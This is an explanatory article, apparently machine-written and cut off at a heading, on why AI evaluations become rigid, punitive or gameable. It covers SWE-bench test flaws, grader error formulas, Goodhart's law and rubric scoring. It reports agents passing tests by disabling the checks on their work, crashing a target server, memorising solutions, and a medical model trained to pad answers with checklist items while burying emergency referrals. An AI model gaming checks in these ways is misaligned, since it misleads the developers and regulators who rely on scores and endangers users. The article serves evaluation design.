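# How AI evaluations become too rigid, too punitive or easy to game, and how to design against each failure

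## How an evaluation produces a score, and three ways it misjudges

An AI evaluation gives a model a set of tasks, grades what it does and combines the grades into a score. Developers use the scores to train models and to check whether a new version has improved. Companies consult them before buying a model, and laboratories and regulators use them to judge whether a model is safe to release. A benchmark is an evaluation published so that others can compare models on it. Early benchmarks for language models mostly tested them on questions and checked their answers. Many current benchmarks are harder to grade because they test agents, which are models that work through a job over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a programming environment.

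A score can mislead because the grading rejects good work, penalizes mistakes so heavily that doing nothing scores best, or awards points for something other than doing the task.

### From task to decision

Every evaluation has a set of tasks, a grader, a rule for combining the grades, and somebody who acts on the result. A task is one problem with its instructions and a standard for success. The grader decides whether a response passes, and can be a program, a person or another language model (a model judge). Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes two things a grader can examine, the transcript (the full log of what the model wrote and did) and the outcome (the state of affairs when it stopped). A booking agent may end its transcript by saying the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

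The aggregation rule turns many grades into one number. Within a task, it may require every check to pass, add up weighted marks and set a threshold, or combine the two. Across tasks, the score is usually the share passed. The choice of rule can change the score considerably. A model that succeeds on 75% of its attempts scores 75% if the evaluator scores each attempt separately, but about 42% if the evaluator requires three successes in a row.

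One example is SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark that OpenAI published in August 2024. Its 500 tasks come from real problem reports in public Python projects. In one, a user complained that pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of how other programs fit together, ignored type hints, the notes programmers write to declare what kind of value a variable holds. The model receives the complaint and the code as it stood before human programmers fixed the problem, but it does not see the tests. After the model edits the code, a grading program runs tests that failed before the human fix and should now pass, along with tests that passed before and should still pass. If any test fails, the model fails the task.

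The score is the share of tasks passed, and people act on it. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), developers came to report the score routinely when they released new models, and tracking this kind of progress is part of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for handling severe risks from its models.

The grader in the pyreverse task can fail a correct repair. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the human programmers happened to create for their own repair and which the complaint never mentions. A model that repairs the diagrams correctly but gives its function another name fails with an import error.

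That is a false rejection, in which the grader fails a response that does the task properly. In a false acceptance, the grader passes a response that does not do the task. Statisticians call these false negatives and false positives. SWE-bench Verified has also produced false acceptances. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman, of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reported runs in which agents had passed by disabling the checks that tested their work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* documents both errors in a successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

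### Rigid, punitive, gameable

An evaluation is *rigid* when it makes many false rejections because it requires details that the task does not. The pyreverse task is rigid. Anthropic found another example in CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing published research, where a grader required "96.124991…" and failed the answer "96.12". After Anthropic fixed this and other faults and ran Claude Opus 4.5 in less restrictive software, the model's score rose from 42% to 95%.

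An evaluation is usually too rigid because its grader checks for something the task's wording doesn't specify. In the pyreverse task, one extra line in the instructions giving the function's name would have fixed this without any change to the tests.

An evaluation is *punitive* when its penalties exceed the harm done, so that avoiding the task scores better than doing it well. Suppose a quiz on film trivia gives 1 point for a right answer, takes away 5 for a wrong one, and gives 0 for declining to answer. A model that answers everything and gets 80% right averages 0.8 − (0.2 × 5) = −0.2 points a question, which is worse than the 0 it would get by never answering.

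The same penalty might be fair for questions about drug doses, so its size alone doesn't determine whether it is punitive. The fault is usually in the aggregation rule, and it can occur even when the grader marks every answer correctly. The choice of tasks can have the same effect without an explicit penalty. Anthropic warns that a team that tests only whether an agent searches the web when it should may end up with an agent that searches for almost everything. Similarly, a safety test made up entirely of harmful requests gives full marks to a model that refuses every request.

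*Gaming* an evaluation means raising the score without the ability or conduct that the evaluator wants to measure. In one security test that Hamin and Edelman reviewed, agents had to exploit a particular flaw in a server. Some crashed the server instead, and the grader passed them.

A developer can game an evaluation too, for instance by training a model on the test questions. When the model itself finds a way to score highly that the designers did not intend, researchers call it reward hacking. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which the model tries things and a numerical reward strengthens whatever scored well. Evaluators also call it cheating, without making any claim about what the model meant to do. According to NIST, the validity of a measurement depends on whether the run violated the evaluator's intent. The model may exploit a weakness in the grader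 or in its environment, such as an internet connection through which it can find the answers.

Some faults make an evaluation too rigid for one model and too generous to another. METR, an independent evaluation group, found that several of its tasks instructed the agent to reach a stated score but were graded on whether it exceeded that score. Anthropic reports that models that followed the instructions lost marks, while models that ignored the stated goal did better.

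### What grader errors do to a score

Let p be the share of tasks that a model really does properly, r the false rejection rate (the share of good responses that the grader fails) and a the false acceptance rate (the share of bad responses that it passes). Then

observed pass rate = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a

The first term is good work that survives the grader. The second is bad work that slips past it.

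Suppose an honest model has p = 0.80 and the grader is somewhat rigid, with r = 0.20 and a = 0.05. Out of 100 tasks, the model does 80 properly. The grader passes 64 of those and 1 of the 20 failures, so the model scores 0.65. A weaker model, with p = 0.60, exploits a loophole that gets half its failures accepted, which raises a to 0.50 for that model. The grader passes 48 of its 60 good responses and 20 of its 40 bad ones, so it scores 0.68 and ranks above the honest model.

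The problem is that a differs between the two models. If both had faced the same grader errors, r = 0.20 and a = 0.05, the weaker model would have scored 0.50 and trailed by 15 points. When r and a are the same for every model, grader errors multiply each true gap by 1 − r − a, which is 0.75 here, and the order doesn't change as long as that factor is positive. Fixing the rigidity would help less than closing the loophole. With r = 0 and the loophole still open, the honest model would score 0.81 and the weaker one 0.80, a gap so small that chance could decide which ranks higher.

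*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to model judges and shows that grader errors inflate low scores and deflate high ones. The errors cancel out when the true success rate is a/(a + r), which is 0.20 for the grader above. That grader therefore scores an honest model too low whenever the model's true success rate is above 0.20.

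An evaluator who knows the error rates can work backwards:

p = (observed pass rate − a) / (1 − r − a)

Lee and colleagues trace this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. The evaluator estimates r and a from a sample of responses that people have also graded. For the honest model, the correction gives (0.65 − 0.05)/0.75 = 0.80, which is right. But if the evaluator uses the same r and a for the weaker model, the result is (0.68 − 0.05)/0.75 = 0.84. The correction leaves the weaker model wrongly ranked above the honest one and widens its lead from 0.03 to 0.04.

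Those numbers are invented, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same pattern in real data, even without a loophole. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, the model Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but two model judges scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points lower. Correcting both models' scores with the same pair of error rates widened those gaps to 33.0 and 21.8 points, because the judges were much worse at telling right from wrong in Gemma's answers than in Qwen's. Comparing two models therefore requires r and a for each, which means paying people to grade more responses.

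The formula also does not capture punitive scoring, since r and a can both be zero on a punitive test. It does not capture contamination either, where the model has seen test items or their answers, in training or by looking them up during the test. If a model reproduces a working repair from memory, the grader is right to pass it, but the score is misleading because p no longer measures what the model can do with a problem it has not seen.

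### Why pressure makes a measure worse

Economists and social scientists met this problem well before language models existed. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), which the British economist Charles Goodhart first presented at a 1975 conference in Sydney, examined Britain's troubled experience with a new approach to monetary policy after 1971. Goodhart's law, in its original form, is that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that a regularity can be real and still depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected. Test scores may likewise track ability well until people train for the test.

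The American psychologist Donald Campbell had a gloomier version, known as Campbell's law. The more a society bases decisions on a quantitative social indicator, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples was a schooling experiment in Texarkana that paid outside contractors according to their pupils' gains in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test.

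*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which a measure can fail to track its goal. Regressional Goodhart occurs because scores are noisy, so selecting the highest score also selects for luck. Extremal Goodhart occurs when pressure pushes the measure into a range where its earlier link with the goal no longer holds. Causal Goodhart occurs when the people in charge intervene on the measure, or on something connected with it, and break its link with the goal, as when a teacher drills pupils in test technique. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when another party exploits the measure for its own aims, as the contractors did in Texarkana.

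According to Manheim and Garrabrant, every inexact measure is subject to the first of these, and how much any of them matters depends on how strongly the measure is optimised. A grader can therefore be accurate enough for reporting results but not for training. If someone runs an evaluation once and only reads the result, a loophole that no model has found does no harm. Selection makes the grader's errors matter more, since a laboratory that tries fifty versions of a model and keeps the top scorer will tend to favour versions whose mistakes the grader misses. Training increases their effect further, because in each round the model produces several responses to each task, the grader marks them, and the training makes the passing ones more likely. The model can then learn to repeat a mistake that it first made by accident and the grader accepted.

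Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of errors in automatically computed rewards and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning. In an experiment by Lv's group, a model whose rewards were wrong on 40% of the questions still improved from about 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% with clean rewards. Another model, however, collapsed at a 30% error rate. Errors that a model can learn to trigger do far more damage. Egashira and colleagues planted such an error in some arithmetic tasks, so that wrong answers were accepted, and the trained model got 0.6% right, compared with 85.6% after clean training. When they made a planted error work only half the time, the model did not exploit it.

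A grader's error rates also change as models improve. One automatic checker in the survey caught 68% of wrong answers at first but only 17% once the model writing them had become stronger. The share of wrong answers it accepted, *a* in the formula, rose from 0.32 to 0.83 even though the grader stayed the same, so error rates measured on last year's models may not hold for this year's.

Evaluators disagree about how to build a sound test. Some want strict automatic checks, in which a program tests the finished work and returns the same verdict every time. Others prefer graded judgement, in which a person or a model judge can give credit for a good answer that nobody foresaw, using a rubric, which is a list of criteria that often carry different weights. A third group would tell the model the penalty for a wrong answer beforehand and let it decide when to abstain. A fourth would first secure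 the test by keeping the answers and the grader out of the model's reach and reading transcripts to find runs in which the model cheated.

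## The case for strict automatic checks, and what they wrongly reject

In mathematics, a strict automatic check usually compares the model's answer with a stored one. In coding, it runs the model's code against a set of tests. There are good reasons to grade this way, and they are mostly practical.

### Why evaluators like programs as graders

A program can grade thousands of responses for very little money, and anyone with the responses and the program can repeat the grading. According to *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026), a study of the quality of AI-written code, researchers widely report test results because the results are easy to reproduce and compare across models. Low cost matters even more in training, where every response the model tries needs a grade.

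Flattery also has no effect on a strict automatic check. Gupta and Joshi describe model judges that approved a response containing only a colon. A program that looks for the number 42 would reject that response, as well as a long, confident explanation that ends in 41. In their survey, rule-based mathematics checkers had a precision of 0.99 or higher, which means that at least 99 of every 100 answers they accepted were right. One study in the survey tested both kinds of grader on the MATH-500 benchmark. The rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the right ones, while a language model accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the right ones.

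A program's mistakes are also easier to prove than a person's. A researcher can save a model's responses, change the grader and grade them again, and any difference in the score must come from the change in grader. Much of the evidence against strict checks comes from experiments of this kind. They would be much harder to run with human judges, who might grade the same response differently the second time.

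The strictest graders check mathematical proofs. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, accepts a proof only if every step follows. But it guarantees only that the proof establishes the statement someone typed in, which may be a bad translation of the original problem. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five Lean benchmarks that reported 4,833 possible faults, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove. Most problems with strict checks arise in this way, because the program correctly applies a standard that differs slightly from the task.

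### Right answers in the wrong format

Before a program can check a model's answer, it has to find that answer in the model's text. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compared three rules for doing this, using the same saved responses from Qwen3-8B to the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Taking the last number in each response gave a score of 90.37%, taking the number after a marker of four hash signs gave 87.87%, and looking for certain phrases and equals signs gave 54.59%.

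Anyone who saw only the last figure would think the model got almost half the problems wrong. That rule was loose, and scores on established benchmarks probably vary less. Gupta and Joshi report that the choice of extraction rule can change scores on MATH, a harder set of problems, by up to 10 points, which is still enough to reorder a close ranking.

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, has more extreme cases. One model, Primus-Merged, scored 0.3% when its whole response had to match the stored answer and 80.0% when the response only had to begin with it. Another model, Gemma-4, produced only two responses out of 1,000 that the grading program could read, and both were correct. Its score was 100% if the evaluator left out the unreadable responses and 0.2% if the evaluator counted them as wrong, and neither score would help anybody choose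 a model.

Once the program has found the answer, it has to decide whether that answer equals the stored one. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 stored answers in ways that could not change their meaning, for instance by adding a full stop, so any checker that rejected a rewrite was wrong. Four widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites they were supposed to handle. When one of them, Math-Verify, ran with its default settings, spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of its failures.

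*Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* reports that Hugging Face adopted Math-Verify to grade mathematics more fairly on its public ranking of models, and that many models rose substantially as a result. Xin's figures show that a better checker can still have many faults. They don't show how much any model's score would change, because real models add stray full stops less often than Xin did.

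Xin also found that one of the four checkers was too forgiving. It allowed an error of one part in 10,000, presumably so that rounding would not matter. It therefore rejected 9,001 when the answer was 9,000, but wrongly accepted 10,001 when the answer was 10,000. It also accepted off-by-one answers whenever the correct answer was larger than that.

*BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), which compared 36 models, found that larger ones generally made fewer formatting errors and that some model families were much better than others at following a required format. Pattern-matching graders lowered many models' scores and changed their ranks. Some of this penalty may be fair, because a model that ignores the required format is less useful when another program has to read its output. But an evaluator who wants to know whether a model can do algebra should report its formatting failures separately.

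Sometimes the stored answer is wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026) revised faulty questions and answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions across many subjects. Eight leading models then scored 7 to 10 points higher on average. The gain was 30 to 40 points on the faulty items alone.

Exact matching works best when a subject has a standard way of writing answers. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, rule-based checkers accepted 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics on average, but only 35% to 58% in general science, where there are more ways to say the same thing.

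### Tests written for somebody else's solution

A grader can run code, so it doesn't have to find an answer in a page of text. SWE-bench, the 2023 benchmark from which OpenAI selected the tasks for SWE-bench Verified, uses two sets of tests. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests check the repair itself, and the PASS_TO_PASS tests, also known as regression tests, check whether the model broke something else while making it.

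The programmers who originally fixed each problem also wrote its FAIL_TO_PASS tests to check their own work, so they had no reason to allow for other solutions. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user complained that the library ignored a setting called `copy`. The library's programmers decided to retire the setting and warn anybody who used it. The hidden test requires the exact wording of that warning, but a model that sees only the complaint can't know that there should be a warning or how to word it.

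OpenAI tried to remove such tasks in 2024. It had 93 software developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three developers to a task, and removed a task if any of the three saw a serious problem. The developers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for vague descriptions, and the screening removed 68.3% in total. GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified, which was drawn from the remaining tasks. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the improvement did not come only from easier tasks.

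The screening still missed many flawed tasks. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked any problem they raised. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were too narrow, enforcing details of one solution and failing others that worked. In another 18.8%, they were too wide, checking for things the description had not asked for. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

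The pyreverse task is one of the narrow ones. The complaint included a short piece of code declaring a variable `a` to be text, and the user wanted the diagram to show `a : String`. An obvious test would draw the diagram and look for those words. The hidden test file instead starts by importing `get_annotation`, so if a solution doesn't define that name, Python stops with an error before running any tests, and the diagram is never checked.

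One task from SymPy, an algebra library, has tests that check more than the task description asks for. The original programmers fixed three problems in one function at once, and their tests cover all three, but the description mentions only one. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed that one correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited. It chose them because a strong model kept failing them, and broken tests are bound to be common among such tasks. The engineers found 82 flawed tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, and the true share may be higher because the audit left out the other 362. If no model could pass any of the 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score was 80.9%, so much of the apparent room for improvement may have been faulty tests. But 83.6% wasn't a firm limit, because GPT-5.2 passed 31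 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, an early sign that models had memorised some of the solutions.

OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark that also takes its tasks from the history of real projects. A few months later, OpenAI audited that benchmark too. An automatic filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents investigated those 286, and a researcher made the final judgement, labelling 200 of them broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken.

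| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro (public tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks reviewed | 138 that o3 did not solve consistently | 286 that a filter had flagged |
| Flawed tasks | 82 | 200 (agents and researcher), 249 (engineers) |
| Share of the whole benchmark | at least 16.4% | 27.4%, 34.1% |

OpenAI sorted the flaws in Pro into four types: tests that were too strict about how the model did the work, instructions that left out requirements the tests enforced, misleading instructions, and tests so weak that an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents did so in 4.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

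The top model had nevertheless scored 80.3% on those 731 tasks. If 27.4% of the tasks were broken, a model that solved only the sound ones would have scored at most 72.6%, so the top model must have passed some broken tasks too. Weak tests can explain part of the difference. In other cases, the model may have happened to choose the solution the tests expected, or have seen it in training.

A count of broken tasks doesn't give the grader's error rates, because a flawed test may still judge most responses correctly. Datacurve tried to measure those rates directly in May 2026. According to VentureBeat, it drew 30 tasks at random from SWE-Bench Pro, ran ten model configurations three times each, and had a model judge decide whether each solution worked. VentureBeat reports that Pro's tests rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. Datacurve's website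 gives 25% and 8%, but doesn't make clear whether the first is a share of all solutions or only correct ones, or whether the second is a share of all solutions or only wrong ones. Datacurve is promoting a competing benchmark, DeepSWE, and its model judge can make mistakes too. Still, its results match OpenAI's finding that strictness is the bigger problem in Pro.

Weak tests may be more common than these audits suggest. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), an auditor took code changes that had passed every test in SWE-bench Verified and wrote new tests to look for differences in behavior from the original programmers' solution. The auditor found differences in 26.8% of the changes, and *SWE-Proof* treats this as evidence that those changes are wrong.

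Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, are more cautious about this kind of evidence. Two correct solutions can behave differently where the task leaves something unspecified, so a difference from the original needs a closer look before anyone calls it a mistake. Some of the 26.8% may be good solutions that stricter tests would wrongly reject.

### When everything has to pass

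SWE-bench fails a solution if a single test fails, and rules like this magnify the effect of small error rates. Suppose a job has 100 steps and an agent does each one correctly 99% of the time. If the errors are independent and the agent never corrects one, the chance of a perfect run is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. At 98% per step it falls to 0.13, and at 99.9% it rises to 0.90.

A grader's errors compound as tests are added. If each of 50 tests has an independent 1% chance of failing a good solution, the solution passes all 50 only about 60% of the time. Adding tests to catch more bad work can therefore make an evaluation more rigid, even when each new test rarely fails a good solution.

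Whether an all-or-nothing rule is fair depends on the job. One wrong digit in an account number can send money to a stranger, while a report with one misspelt name is still mostly useful. ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, has both partial and all-or-nothing scores. An agent gets a finished program that it can run but not read, and has to write a new program that behaves identically. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* explains that the agent's grade is the share of tests the new program passes, but a task counts as solved only if the program passes them all. One task is to rebuild the database program SQLite, and a copy that passed 99% of the tests would be impressive but still count as unsolved.

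Strict scoring can also make steady progress look like a sudden jump. In the early 2020s, researchers noticed that some abilities seemed to appear abruptly as language models grew. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of metric was often responsible. If successive models get each step of the 100-step job right 95%, 97%, 99% and 99.9% of the time, their chances of a perfect run are 0.6%, 5%, 37% and 90%. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored models' arithmetic to give partial credit, the improvement looked much smoother.

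That argument concerned models of the GPT-3 generation, and later work has qualified it. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues found that some abilities improved sharply only after a model's error in predicting text had fallen below a threshold, even when they used smoother measures. So strict scoring can create the appearance of a jump, but it doesn't explain every jump. The risk is greatest in tests for dangerous abilities, where a laboratory that watches only the strict score might see it rise from 5% to 37% between one model and the next. A score for partial progress would have given the laboratory more warning.

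### Repairing the checks

Most of these faults can be fixed while keeping a program as the grader. Short answers are the easiest case. The evaluator can tell the model exactly where to put its answer, ignore stray spaces and full stops, and, as Xin did, test the checker on the answer key written in several ways. Xin also recommends reporting how often the checker returned a verdict, which would have shown that Gemma-4's 100% was based on two readable responses.

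For code, the main remedy is to test what the program does and ignore how it is structured. *SWE-sweep* (2026), a benchmark on finding and fixing bugs, reviews its hidden tests under the rule that any reasonable fix should pass. One test broke this rule by requiring the exact wording of an error message, and another by importing a helper function that only the original programmers' fix had introduced. A third expected version numbers in exactly two parts, so it would have failed a fix that returned (2, 18, 1) for version 2.18.1.

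DeepSWE takes the same approach from the start. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes it as 113 newly written tasks with hand-written graders that check observable behaviour. In Datacurve's audit, those graders accepted wrong solutions 0.3% of the time and rejected correct ones 1.1% of the time. Datacurve was auditing its own product, but the figures suggest that the high error rates on SWE-Bench Pro come largely from reusing tests that programmers wrote for another purpose.

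If other software will call a function by a particular name, the instructions should state that name. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every published coding score come with a list of the interface details that the tests assume. Ganhotra also complains that OpenAI published the results of its two audits but not the verdict on each task. Without those verdicts, other researchers can't recalculate old scores using only the sound tasks.

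Instructions can also give away too much. *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark of 202 tasks, used an AI auditor to look for hints about how to write the solution, and the auditor blanked out parts of the description in 56 tasks. The evaluator has to tell the model what other software will rely on and leave the rest of the design to the model.

Even careful test writers will miss some hidden requirements, so they should try the tests on several correct solutions by people or models who have not seen the original. The original solution won't reveal these requirements, because the tests were written so that it passes. The other solutions may look quite different from it. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 45 of 177 correct code changes differed from the developers' own, some of them in a different part of the program.

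A few extra solutions may not be enough to reveal that a test suite rejects valid work. If it rejects 20% of valid solutions, three independent ones will all pass about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), and the author won't notice the fault. The author needs 14 for a 95% chance of finding it. Language models can write that many cheaply, but if the solutions all use the same approach, the author learns little more from them than from one.

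The tests also need to fail bad solutions. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a method that generates plausible but wrong code changes and writes new tests to reject them, while trying not to tie those tests to the original programmers' choices. Automatically written tests need checking too. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 61.9% of the tests that language models wrote to fix weak graders were defective and rejected even the original solution.

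*Longtail-SWE* shows that repairing tests can make them either more lenient or stricter. One of its tasks asked for a function to accept text in a new format. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote three solutions that accepted both the new format and the old one. The original tests rejected all three because of how the solutions handled the old format, but the repaired tests accepted them. In another task, the original tests covered only some of the required error types and accepted an incomplete solution, which the repaired tests rejected.

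These repairs all require the evaluator to specify in advance, in terms a program can check, what a good result looks like. Whether code works can often be specified this way, but *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* points out that code can pass every test and still be needlessly complicated, repetitive or fragile. It is hard to write a test for whether another programmer will understand the code next year.

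## The case for graded judgement by rubric, and how it is gamed

Maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes go into a software project, routinely judge whether new code is clear and fits in with the rest. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) estimates that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the SWE-bench Verified solutions that passed the tests and came from AI agents of 2024 and 2025, after adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions. The agents might have done better with a chance to revise their work after criticism, as a human contributor would. But anyone who took the test score as the share of problems an agent could finish unaided would have overestimated that share about twofold.

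### Work with many good forms

A doctor can answer a worried parent well in two sentences or in ten, and no stored answer will match both. The same is true of market reports and program designs. Judges don't need to match responses to a stored answer, and they can also give partial credit, for example to an answer that identifies the illness but is vague about what to do next.

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, does this with a rubric. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes it as 5,000 health conversations, developed with 262 physicians across 60 countries. The physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation and gave each one a weight, positive for things a good answer does and negative for things it should avoid. A model judge decides which criteria apply to a response, and the score is

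score = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights)

A response meets a negative criterion when it does the bad thing the criterion describes. If a response earns 12 of 20 possible points and loses 4 for meeting a negative criterion, its score is (12 − 4)/20 = 0.40. Developers use the same kind of sum in training. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes methods that reward a model with a weighted sum of its marks on each criterion.

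Graders can also compare work without a checklist. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals in 44 occupations write 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The tasks took an expert seven hours on average to complete. For 220 of them, other experts in the same occupation ranked unlabelled work, some by models and one by a human professional. The best model of October 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human in 47.6% of comparisons. It stood out for formatting and layout, and GPT-5 for accuracy, so a client who cared only about correct figures might have ranked them differently.

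This kind of grading takes a lot of expert time. Patwardhan and colleagues took three samples per task from each model and had three experts grade each sample, which makes 1,980 gradings per model. A comparison took over an hour on average, so testing one model would take about 2,000 hours if each comparison covered only that model's work.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding benchmark that combines strict checks with judgement, from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Maintainers write tasks for their own projects and divide the criteria into blockers, which would stop them from accepting a change, and non-blockers, such as readability. A solution that fails any blocker scores 0. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of criteria it meets. Programs test behaviour, and a model judge assesses style. If a solution uses an unexpected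 function name, a language model can adapt the tests to it. This might have prevented SWE-bench Verified from rejecting the correct pyreverse repairs.

In one task, the model has to route every warning in a C++ program through a new function, `LOG_WARNING`. When a warning ran to several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and sent the rest straight to the error stream. The user would see the same text, so a behavioural test would pass this. A blocker fails it, because the warning would be split if somebody later changed where `LOG_WARNING` sends its output. That objection is sensible, but another maintainer might have asked for a quick correction instead of rejecting the whole change. A blocker can be as rigid as a bad unit test if it turns one person's preference into a condition for any credit.

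Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has 43% more blocking criteria than the previous version. Some test for thoroughness, such as whether a model told about a bug in one place also fixes it in a neighbouring place. Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 54.6% to 45.5% between versions, and Gemini 4 Argon's fell from 47.5% to 26.3%. The tasks are also larger, so the new criteria may explain only part of the drops. In November, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

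### How easy points make up for a vital one

FrontierCode needs blockers because, under a plain weighted sum, a response can make up for a serious failure with points earned elsewhere. Suppose a man writes that he has crushing chest pain and a numb left arm. A rubric gives 10 points for telling him to call an ambulance at once, and 5 points for each of six other items: naming a heart attack as a possible cause, listing other causes, describing the tests a hospital would run, telling him to note when the pain began, recommending a later check-up, and offering advice on diet. A response that never mentions an ambulance can still score 30 out of 40.

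A short answer that tells him to call an ambulance because this could be a heart attack scores 15/40, or 0.375. A long answer that covers all six other points but never mentions an ambulance scores 30/40, or 0.75.

Giving the ambulance criterion more weight would fix this only if the increase were large. If its weight is w, the short answer earns w + 5 points and the long one earns 30, so the short answer wins only when w is above 25, more than five times the weight of any other criterion. With thirty easy criteria instead of six, w would have to exceed 145.

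Few human doctors would write the long answer, but a model in training might well learn to, because a weighted sum gives each criterion a fixed number of points however hard it is to meet. Recognising an emergency takes clinical reasoning that a small model may not reliably have, but it can easily add a reminder to drink plenty of water.

### Higher scores and worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) tested what this does to a real model. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small model with downloadable weights, on medical questions that came with rubrics. In each of 300 training steps, the model wrote eight answers to each of 64 questions, a judge model checked them against the rubric, and the weighted sum became the reward.

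The researchers then scored the model on HealthBench in two ways, both with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the model judge. *Coverage* is the ordinary HealthBench score, which uses the criteria written for each conversation. *Appropriateness* uses separate criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training. These concern whether the answer gets the decision right for the particular user, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly.

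Average coverage over three training runs rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while average appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A developer who looked only at coverage, the usual score, would have reported an improvement.

The trained model's answers were about four times as long as before. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever," it replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that conversation, one of which was that the answer should not bury the referral in verbose text. In another case, it wrote 2,165 characters before advising a call to 911. Two model judges also found the answers worse when they compared them blind, without a rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 65.7% of the pairs it could decide, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 93.6%.

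The researchers detected the incentive before training the model, by editing its answers to 300 medical cases and recording how the reward changed. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, and adding a needless high-risk test made almost no difference. An answer that left out its key advice but named a checklist item could therefore score about six points higher.

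To test whether length was the cause, the researchers halved the maximum length of a response and trained the model again. Answers became 42% shorter, but appropriateness barely changed, at 27.1. Tripling the weight of the critical criteria didn't help either (25.3), which fits the chest-pain arithmetic. A penalty for drifting away from the original model restored most of the appropriateness, but only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning much.

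The choice of judge didn't cause the pattern. GPT-5.6-luna, from a different model family, ranked eleven versions of the model in nearly the same order as DeepSeek-V4-Pro did (a rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 means the same order). Coverage also rose and appropriateness also fell under a judge from the family that had supplied the training reward, though appropriateness fell by 8.2 points instead of 28.1.

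To test the training data, the researchers fine-tuned the untrained model to imitate example answers from the same collection of rubrics, without any reward. Its appropriateness rose to 66.3 and its coverage matched that of the best reward-trained model, so imitation looks like the better choice for medical advice in this experiment. Imitation also improved the model's writing and dialogue, but lowered its score by 5.7 points on the medical exam benchmark MedQA and by 5.1 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

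### Making criteria count together

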